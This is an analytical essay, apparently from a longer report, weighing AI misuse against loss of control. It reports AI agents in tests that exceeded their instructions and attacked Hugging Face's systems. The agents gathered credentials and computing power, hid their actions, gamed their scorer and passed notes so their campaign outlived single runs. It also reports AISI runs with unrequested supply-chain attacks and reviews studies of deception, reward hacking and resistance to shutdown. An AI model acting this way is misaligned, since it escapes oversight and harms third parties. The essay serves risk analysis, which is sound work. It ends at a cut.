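Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's that agents can defeat a barrier, since the barrier may not have been working, but they are just as relevant to how agents behave when nothing stops them. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Anthropic and Meta found their breaches only when they reviewed their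 tests after OpenAI's announcement. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies look, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that agents are getting worse.

Controlled tests avoid some of this problem because testers count every run. In one set of tests by the UK's AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Such a count can include both minor and serious oversteps.

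AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Astra might be more willing to attack, but because the figures count completed attacks, it might also just be better at finishing them. Either would be concerning, but they would need different remedies.

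### What the experiments add

A review from October 2026 tried to judge the experimental evidence as a whole. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control:

| Property | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to get a result | Weakly plausible |
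| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing what the developer wanted | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
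| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about its own circumstances | Weakly implausible |

Three of the review's authors rated each study separately on whether it measured the property, covered all of it and would apply outside the experiment. They called a result "speculative" if the study had a serious failing on any of these. If their doubts were mostly moderate, they called it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the result pointed. No study earned a top mark for applying outside the experiment. The only two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions.

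"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The same 19 studies would get this grade whether the true risk were 1% or 50%. Uuk and colleagues also argue that some of the missing evidence may never be gathered, because a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would be irresponsible. This is a fair point, but if weak evidence is compatible with any level of risk, people who are worried about loss of control can't use it as support either.

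Three of the six authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training more powerful models. The authors also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. Both might have pushed the verdict towards alarm, but it is still modest.

The verdict also covers only models available by mid-2025, although the review was published in October 2026. The Hugging Face attack provides some of the missing realism, at least for reward hacking, because the agents attacked a real company's live systems to improve their scores. The attack also casts doubt on the low rating for situational awareness. The agents worked out that many copies were running in parallel, discussed how they would be scored and tried to find out where their records were kept. They got important facts wrong, but they were plainly using information about their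 own situation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before these incidents became public, found early signs of the relevant capabilities but none strong enough for loss of control. It described the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous", as quoted in the Korea Times. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also said that current capabilities are insufficient. It treats recent experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about individual abilities, which a system would have to combine before people could lose control altogether.

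Almost none of this evidence concerns the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which Uuk and colleagues leave out. There is a little evidence about its early stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings suggest that people can lose skill and vigilance quite quickly, but they are far from showing that a society couldn't take back the decisions it had handed over.

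### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues use the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. OpenAI could do neither for much of July, so the attack meets their definition. It doesn't meet the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because people regained control within weeks and with losses that were small compared with a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees, and the attack looks like a deviation, the mildest of them.

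It is more useful to ask what the attack shows about capability, propensity and opportunity, the three conditions for a real loss of control.

The agents were more capable than most earlier experiments could have shown. They found new security flaws, divided up the work and got deep into a real company's network. But to stay beyond human control, an AI must also withstand a determined effort to remove it, and these agents lost their access to Hugging Face when the company locked them out. They also misjudged the scorer, wrongly predicted when their machines would restart and sometimes undid each other's work. The Safety Report's conclusion about capability probably still held in July, though by a smaller margin than in February.

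The evidence on propensity is much more worrying. People directing AI agents have stolen more data than was taken in this attack, but in those cases a person wanted the break-in. Here, hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, gathered login details and computing resources that might be useful later, and hid some of what they did. They were still only trying to pass a test, and such a short-term goal is reassuring up to a point. But agents whose runs were ending passed their notes to others with more time left, so the project continued after many of them had stopped. Short-lived agents can therefore sustain a longer campaign than any of them planned.

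OpenAI largely created the opportunity. It gave the agents a shared system with serious flaws and budgets that let many of them run for days, and its staff did not stop the tests when the first warnings came. These problems can be fixed, and OpenAI says it is adding stronger isolation, better alerts and monitoring of agents' reasoning. But companies often test their newest models with safeguards removed, so similar opportunities will keep arising unless the surrounding security improves faster than the models do.

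These facts support two readings. The first is that the attack is an early instance of what people have feared for years, in that training rewarded the wrong thing and the agents learned to deceive their evaluator and acquire access as a means to an end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes this view. The Straits Times quotes him calling the agents "a fanatically devoted collective", and he has forecast that a more capable group could take over the internet. The second reading is that a company ran a dangerous test in a poorly contained environment, and ordinary security work ended it. Sceptics add that AI companies benefit from such warnings, which advertise their products' power and may encourage regulation that favours them.

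The sceptics' point is a good reason to discount Amodei's forecast, but not to discount the transcripts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling the incident a simple security failure, yet CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The outside researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat.

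The two readings are compatible, because the first mainly explains why the agents attacked and the second why the harm stayed limited, but they lead to different predictions. If the main problem was poor test security, breaches should become rarer as companies isolate their tests, even as agents become more capable. If the main problem is what agents learn in training, better isolation will help for a while, but agents will keep looking for ways out, and more capable ones will find more of them.

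The July attack is strong evidence for part of the third of Carlsmith's six premises, that developers can easily end up with systems that seek power in ways they didn't intend. It is weaker evidence that developers would release such systems, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. It barely affects the fifth premise, that people would permanently fail to stop such systems. Increasing the third premise's probability from 40% to 80% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would raise the estimated risk from about 5% to about 10%. By that estimate, people would still probably avoid the catastrophe.

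## Which danger would come first?

An AI system can help someone commit murder without being able to escape its developers' control. This suggests that misuse will become dangerous first, and that loss of control will threaten people only if they survive misuse. The pseudonymous writer yieldthought made this argument in *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The essay concludes that people worry too much about misalignment, and spend too much on it, compared with deliberate harm.

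### Why misuse might come first

Yieldthought expects gradual progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any job a person can. Each new system reaches a research group first and everyone else soon afterwards. Before AGI there will be a very capable but not quite superhuman system, which the essay calls AGI-1, and some people will use it for harm. Image generators had already followed this pattern. DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people and pornography, and both were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, a similar open-weight model.

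Misuse requires less capable AI than loss of control does. Yieldthought thinks misalignment mainly becomes a problem once people can no longer thoroughly check what an AI produces. Nobody seriously worries that Stable Diffusion is hiding hypnotic messages in its pictures, because it isn't capable of that, but people can already use it to hurt others.

Small harms from misuse have mostly come before those from loss of control. State-backed spies were using Claude to break into organisations by September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff could have read the messages those agents sent each other, and they didn't stop the tests in time. A misaligned system can therefore cause trouble while its work is still easy to understand, by doing more of it than anyone reads. The two dangers may arrive closer together than yieldthought assumed.

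### The arithmetic of survival

The essay responds to an estimate by Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. Beckstead estimated that if somebody develops AGI by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control. He called such figures fair betting odds and didn't claim that a detailed model supported them. Yieldthought replies that the 15% makes sense only if humanity has first survived the misuse of weaker systems.

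Let m be the probability that misuse causes an existential catastrophe before any AI can escape control. Let c be the probability of an existential loss of control if humanity survives that period. The total risk is then

m + (1 − m)c

The second term is the part that comes from loss of control. It shrinks as m grows, because fewer possible futures get far enough to face it. With c at 15%, the results are:

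| Misuse (m) | Loss of control, (1 − m)c | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| 13% | 13.1% | 26.1% |
| 40% | 9.0% | 49.0% |
| 67% | 5.0% | 72.0% |

Misuse is the larger part only if m, the chance that people will use not-quite-superhuman AI to end humanity's prospects, exceeds about 13%. Yieldthought calls survival of misuse the dominant factor but gives no value for m. Most of the essay's examples (a revenge attack on a former partner, a manipulated election) fall far short of ending humanity's prospects.

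In the comments, yieldthought goes further and puts the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%". Early misuse alone could lower the risk that far only if 1 − m were less than a third, which means m would have to exceed two thirds. Hardly anyone thinks misuse is that dangerous, but yieldthought gives two other reasons for the low estimate. Work on preventing deliberate harm might also make AI easier to align. And misuse might be so hard to prevent that governments slow or stop AI research, as moratoriums slowed work on nuclear and biological weapons, so that nobody builds the more dangerous systems by 2070.

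Together, these reasons can greatly reduce the risk from loss of control. Suppose m is 10%, the chance that somebody then builds AI able to escape control is 70%, and better safeguards have cut c from 15% to 7%. The risk from loss of control is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.07, or about 4.4%. Most of the reduction comes from the two further reasons, and both depend on people acting on the danger, so they are poor grounds for telling people to stop working on it.

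Part of the drop from 15% to under 5% may also arise because Beckstead's 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, while yieldthought's figure is unconditional. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100, with somewhat more weight on the earlier decades. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2070, so his unconditional risk by that date was about 6%. Starting from 6%, an m of about 17% would bring the risk below 5%. His 15% also left out most futures in which misuse destroys humanity first, since nobody would develop AGI in them. Yieldthought is right that the figure depends on surviving misuse, but overstates how much this corrects Beckstead's estimate.

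### Replies to the essay

One reader answered that misuse can prevent a later loss of control only if the misuse is itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that systems below superintelligence could do that much damage. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misuse that kills at least a million people, but only one in 50 such catastrophes would end humanity's prospects. Then m is 0.4%, and the part from loss of control stays at 14.9%. Misuse would be more likely than loss of control to kill at least a million people, but it would barely lower the later risk.

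Yieldthought responded with the example of someone who tells every new AI to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. An AI with those orders should become an existential danger at least slightly earlier than one with innocent orders. (ChaosGPT later received much the same order and came nowhere near carrying it out.) Yieldthought thought the gap would be tiny, because an AI that could carry out the order would be almost capable enough to be dangerous without it. Preventing this kind of misuse would therefore give researchers little extra time to work on control. This seems right, and it means that the most destructive misuse would precede loss of control by the least time.

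Another reader worried about AI that spreads like a plague, growing too fast for its environment and destroying most life before it collapses. Such an AI wouldn't need to be clever enough to run the world afterwards. Yieldthought again replied that this kind of AI would appear much earlier if somebody rewarded it for spreading.

Another objection concerns the essay's claim that solving misuse would almost certainly solve misalignment. To stop an AGI from doing harm on a cunning person's orders, developers must ensure that it does not do harm of its own accord, whoever gives the orders, and that people with bad intentions cannot command it. The first requirement is the control problem, so anybody who has fully solved misuse must already have solved control. Yieldthought broadly accepted this point if AGI appeared ready-made, but said it neglects the weaker systems that come first.

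Both sides have a point, but about different systems. Ordinary safeguards can make today's chatbots less useful to criminals without a general solution to the control problem, because these chatbots aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. The same safeguards might fail against a system that is, and yieldthought concedes that stronger AI might subvert methods developed for weaker AI. The essay also relies on society's experience of keeping weapons from doing harm, but earlier weapons couldn't look for ways around the rules.

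### How takeoff changes the order

The length of misuse's head start depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly new capabilities spread. Three quantities give a rough estimate:

- G is the number of years, at today's pace of progress, between AI that makes catastrophic misuse feasible and AI that could escape control.
- s is how many times faster than today progress becomes.
- L is the delay, in years, between a laboratory having a capability and very many people having it.

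Misuse through broad access becomes possible L years after the first dangerous system exists in a laboratory. Loss of control becomes possible G/s years after that system. The head start of misuse is therefore

G/s − L

Suppose G is four years and L is nine months, which covers a few months of internal testing and about half a year for open-weight models to catch up. At today's pace, society would face more than three years of catastrophic misuse risk before loss of control became possible. If progress became four times as fast, that period would shrink to three months. If it became eight times as fast, loss of control would become possible three months before catastrophic misuse.

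This is why a slow takeoff favours yieldthought's argument and a fast one weakens it. In the essay, yieldthought acknowledges this by assuming a takeoff that is "anything less than explosive", citing the physical limits of computation and production, but doesn't show how those limits set the speed. The formula is also too simple, since L would not stay fixed. Other companies might shorten L by using AI to catch up faster, while a leading company might lengthen it by keeping its best systems to itself for longer.

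L stays in the formula even if takeoff is slow, and it got little attention in the 2022 exchange. Yieldthought compares the same AI with good and bad instructions and concludes that the AI with bad instructions will do damage first. But the people most likely to give bad instructions don't have the newest AI. Its developers do, and they can lose control of it without releasing it. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. A government or a rogue employee could also misuse an internal system, but that wouldn't be misuse through broad access.

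People who expect a fast takeoff often cite how quickly AI has passed people in narrow fields. The essay *AGI Ruin* gives the example of AlphaZero, which overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It argues that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets an upper limit on AGI. The example is a good reason not to expect progress to stop at the human level. It is weaker evidence about speed in the rest of the world, because a Go program can play huge numbers of games, each with a certain result. Hacking gives similarly quick feedback, but biology doesn't.

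A second argument for speed is that AI could do the research that improves AI. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, an older talk, argues that abundant labour from AGI could speed up software progress considerably, even without a massive increase in computing power for experiments. If computing power were the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

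### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Scientific American reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025. The company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago.

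Producing eight times as much code may speed up AI progress by much less than eight times. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes this part eight times as fast. The code then takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, for a total of 65%, so development is about 1.5 times as fast. The extra code may also be less valuable, since engineers will try more marginal ideas when code takes less time to write. The figures on code output also come from a company with an obvious interest in showing how useful its product is.

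With the invented values above, a further acceleration of 1.5 times would cut the gap between misuse and loss of control from more than three years to just under two. That would leave much less time to prepare, but misuse would still come first.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop the next generation of AI, is already beginning across the industry. Anthropic uses the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says of this, "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because they define the term differently. AI that speeds up human researchers makes s somewhat larger, but AI that no longer needs them could make s very large, because the number of researchers would then depend on how many chips a company owns. The evidence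 so far shows the milder effect, and we can't tell from it whether the stronger one is a year away or twenty.

### Amodei's forecast about the internet

In an essay on 12 September 2026, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei wrote that one form of loss of control could occur within 6 to 12 months. He described a swarm of agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, that could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some later accounts are milder. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, describes the swarm taking over only large parts of the internet.

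The forecast is about what agents could be capable of between March and September 2027, not whether they will do it. It also assumes a swarm about as misaligned as the one in July. A year without a takeover would therefore not prove Amodei wrong.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects reactions from security specialists, several of them scathing. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such forecasts leave out the steps between the concept and reality. Sabin adds that the July agents were being tested without their usual safeguards.

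Others thought agents could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, since breaking into just a few widely used software providers would affect the whole world. There is some evidence that AI can help attacks spread. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts, who didn't have to click on anything.

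Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, made the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing, because the hijacked machines do the work. A swarm of agents also needs AI models and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while running an open-weight model requires somebody to pay for the computing, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

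That constraint seems real but fairly weak. Some extortionists already use stolen AI accounts, so a swarm could try to steal computing power too. It also wouldn't need a capable model on every hijacked machine, because a few thousand agents in data centres could direct millions of computers running simple malicious programs. But the agents would need specialised chips, which most home and office computers don't have, and defenders would know which companies own large numbers of these chips. Cutting off the agents would be much easier than cleaning every infected computer. Amodei's forecast of very serious damage therefore seems more plausible than his forecast of a takeover of the entire internet.

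In hacking, the same ability serves both dangers. A swarm of AI agents that could seize much of the internet on its own initiative could also do it on a criminal's orders. G in the formula is then close to zero, and the order of the two dangers depends on who gets the ability first. On Amodei's dates, agents inside a laboratory might have it between March and September 2027. With a lag of about six months for cyber capabilities, criminals might have an open-weight equivalent between September 2027 and March 2028. They could get it sooner by tricking a commercial model or stealing access to one, or later if the forecast is too early. For this one kind of catastrophe, loss of control could well come before broad access.

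Other warnings from the industry put both dangers in the same short period. Rai reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that current systems can't do damage on the scale that may become possible, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if security doesn't improve. In August, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter saying that organisations might have only months to strengthen their defences before attackers could use much more capable AI. These companies know their own unreleased models, but many also sell AI or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

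The botnet in Amodei's scenario would cause more than $100 billion in losses, which some experts count as a catastrophe, but it might kill far fewer than a million people. A biological weapon is still the more likely route to a million deaths, and there misuse seems to be ahead of loss of control. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5, partly as a precaution, as able to give significant help toward such a weapon, whereas expert reviews in 2026 found that no system could yet escape human control. The order is much less clear for catastrophes that could end humanity's prospects. Misuse and loss of control would both probably require AI well beyond today's to cause one, and laboratories will have that AI before anyone else.

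### Does coming first mean ranking first?

In the survival formula, the total risk is the same whichever danger comes first. Suppose m is 5% and c is 15%. Humanity survives both dangers with probability 0.95 × 0.85, so the total risk is 19.25%. If misuse comes first, it accounts for 5 points of this and loss of control for 14.25. If loss of control comes first, it accounts for 15 points and misuse for 4.25. The order only affects whether 0.75 of a point is counted under misuse or loss of control.

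The value of prevention doesn't depend on the order either. Cutting the misuse risk, m, by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.85 points, because loss of control would still occur in 15% of the cases where misuse is prevented. Cutting the loss-of-control risk, c, by one point lowers the total by 0.95 points. Reducing loss of control by a point therefore helps slightly more here, even though misuse comes first.

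The formula also treats misuse as a test that humanity passes once, but people could keep misusing AI after loss of control became possible, with better systems each year. Suppose misuse carries an existential risk of 0.2% a year from 2027, and loss of control carries 1% a year from 2031. Taken separately, misuse has about a 4.7% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050, and loss of control about 18%. The four-year head start adds less than one percentage point to the risk from misuse. If the yearly risks were swapped, misuse would be the much larger danger, but the head start would again explain little of the difference.

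Timing is a better reason to rank misuse first for someone deciding what to do this year. The earlier danger leaves less time to prepare, and researchers can study it in systems that already exist. Work on a later danger may turn out to address the wrong kind of AI. A funder could spend on misuse now and move to work on loss of control as that danger gets closer.

That plan fails if the later danger needs more preparation. Suppose catastrophic misuse becomes feasible in 2028 and loss of control in 2031. If a country can set up screening of DNA orders in one year, it can start in 2027. If researchers need six years to learn how to align very capable AI, they should have started in 2025. Amodei argues for slowing down because of this kind of time shortage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that he thinks even an extra year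 or two to work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

An early misuse disaster could raise or lower the later risk of losing control of AI. Governments might respond by restricting AI so tightly that loss of control became much less likely, which is part of yieldthought's case. Or they might decide that they need the most powerful AI for their own defence, and rush to build it with fewer checks. In the first case, failing to prevent misuse would reduce the later risk, but only through a disaster. In the second, preventing misuse would also reduce the risk of losing control, which would be a much stronger reason to deal with misuse first than its timing.

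## Which danger could do more lasting harm?

Which disaster comes first matters less if people could recover from only one of them. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, warns of deliberate misuse, widespread damage to society, and "an irreversible loss of human control". It describes only the last of these as irreversible, and permanence is the main argument for ranking loss of control first.

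### Why loss of control might be permanent

Most people who attack others with AI want something limited, such as money or revenge. Someone who wants mass death still has limited money and few helpers, and the police can arrest them. After an attack, nearly everyone else wants to repair the damage, and they have AI tools of their own.

A capable misaligned system might not have these limits. It wouldn't age, and it could copy itself to new machines before anyone shut down the old ones and change its methods whenever a countermeasure worked. Unlike an earthquake or a virus, it would also have a reason to prevent human recovery if that recovery threatened its goal.

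Two historical cases suggest that recovery depends on what the survivors face afterwards as well as on how many there are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the death toll of the Black Death at more than a quarter of Europe's population, and European societies recovered. European diseases killed 98% of the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America, and colonists then took most of their land, so the survivors had little chance to rebuild. The comparison is rough, because losing 98% of a population is far worse than losing a quarter.

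This argument depends on the system being very capable. People could recover from most of what agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might do. The argument is also only about how bad loss of control could be at its worst, not how likely that is.

Power concentration, another kind of misuse, could also last a very long time, because a ruling group with advanced AI would no longer need soldiers and officials who could turn against it. The argument that loss of control is permanent while people can recover from misuse is therefore strongest for misuse through broad access, where the attackers are criminals, cults or lone individuals.

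### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A weapon can also do permanent damage if many people can make it and the knowledge of how to make it can't be erased. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

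Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. After the first explosions it could confiscate glass and batteries, though pieces of glass would remain for years. Some people would use the bomb out of hatred, for extortion, or out of curiosity. If one person in 10 million did so, about 800 bombs would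 go off.

Society might then collapse until nobody could build a bomb any more. But survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return as soon as they could make sheet glass and electricity again. Attacks could resume even after all the original attackers had died, which is a good answer to the claim that people recover from misuse.

The frequency of attacks then matters as much as their severity. A population that grows by 1% a year recovers from a 15% loss in about 16 years. If an attack killed 15% of people every 30 years, the population would still grow over time. If such attacks came every ten years, it would nearly halve in a century, even though it could have recovered from any single attack.

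Bostrom's more exact version of the urn metaphor is the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

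He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's scenario | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up |
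| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that people set off by accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Misuse through broad access is the easy-nukes type, which includes other weapons besides bombs. Bostrom considers a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If they can make only one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction and civilisation might not be vulnerable. But one such group would be enough to destroy civilisation if the weapon were a germ that kills billions after a single release, and Bostrom expects this would probably happen within a few years.

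The other types describe loss of control of AI fairly well. Companies racing to build systems they know they may be unable to control are in much the same position as rivals tempted to strike first. A gradual handover of decisions resembles global warming, since each firm's step is small. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI) the most discussed instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to worry about both dangers, and only part of it supports ranking misuse higher.

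### What the hypothesis leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, he thinks far stronger policing or global governance could in principle prevent the devastation. A commenter on the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* complains that the urn makes devastation seem inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing balls must eventually draw a black one. In practice, a great deal would depend on what else people had invented by then. A lethal virus, for example, would be much less dangerous if people could already make a new vaccine in a week.

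Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but deliberately chooses a lower threshold. Someone could therefore accept that technology will one day let a cult kill a billion people and still think that only loss of control threatens the species.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he replies that he has yet to see data showing small groups doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers. AI-assisted hacking may be starting to provide such data for theft and espionage, but there still seems to be none for deaths. That is evidence against a steady rise, but a single new technology could cause a catastrophe without one. If people could make a nuclear weapon with little more than glass and a battery, deaths from such weapons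 would have been zero every year until somebody tried it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A weapon that is easy to make can devastate civilisation only if somebody is willing to use it. The best-known group to combine apocalyptic aims with technical skill is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987. Nielsen reports that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties, some with expertise in science and technology. At first the cult only predicted an apocalypse, which was to start in 1997 with a nuclear conflict between the United States and Japan. After it tried and failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the apocalypse themselves.

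The cult ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. It tried several times to use what it made. Its attempt to weaponise anthrax largely failed, but it carried out local nerve agent attacks that killed dozens of people and affected thousands. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people.

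That last figure is a count of lethal doses, not an estimate of how many people the cult could have reached. The gap between four million and a few dozen shows how much of the difficulty lies in delivery, and better advice might narrow it. Nielsen worries that superintelligent AI could greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence", since most people who want to end the world are not very capable and many are mentally ill.

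Writers disagree about what Aum wanted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie state that it sought biological weapons in order to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species* that the cult meant to spare its own several thousand members, and Nielsen likewise describes them as an elect who expected to be saved. The difference matters greatly for permanence, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Aum could therefore have succeeded completely without ending the species.

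Another group, R.I.S.E., wanted to kill most of humanity with germs to protect nature, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued that engineered viruses could bring about human extinction. None of these groups came close to having the means. They do show that some people have such aims, and in the easy-nukes type of case a handful is enough. But we can't infer from these groups how many such people there would be if the means were available.

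### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one.

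Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pathogens came closer to killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

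The third route was heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The AI would have to organise production of the gases while evading international monitoring.

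Vermeer's team concluded that AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without people after society collapsed. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but Vermeer thinks somebody could create AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

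Human attackers would face most of the same obstacles as an AI, but the two differ most in what they would need to keep going after the collapse. A cult that wanted to hunt down the last survivors would have to live through the disaster with working transport and weapons, and then its members would have to die too. An AI would have to run power stations and repair computers without human workers, which no system today can do. An AI that could do this would be better placed than any group of people to kill the remaining survivors.

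### Control without extinction

About a month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies such threats, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI might likewise take control after killing relatively few people, or none, if it could hire, deceive or persuade enough others. It could then cause extinction later by any method, with no deadline.

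One reader objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. That seems a fair defence of the study, but the Observatory's point matters more for the comparison with misuse, since people could permanently lose their future without dying out. An AI in control might have no reason to exterminate anybody, and people would still have no say in what happened to them.

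But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries' armies drove the Germans out. An AI would need some equivalent of an occupying army, and it would have to win everywhere, or at least leave no free country strong enough to liberate the others. That makes a permanent takeover much harder than the figure of one death in 8,000 suggests, though still probably easier than causing extinction.

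### Estimates for engineered pathogens

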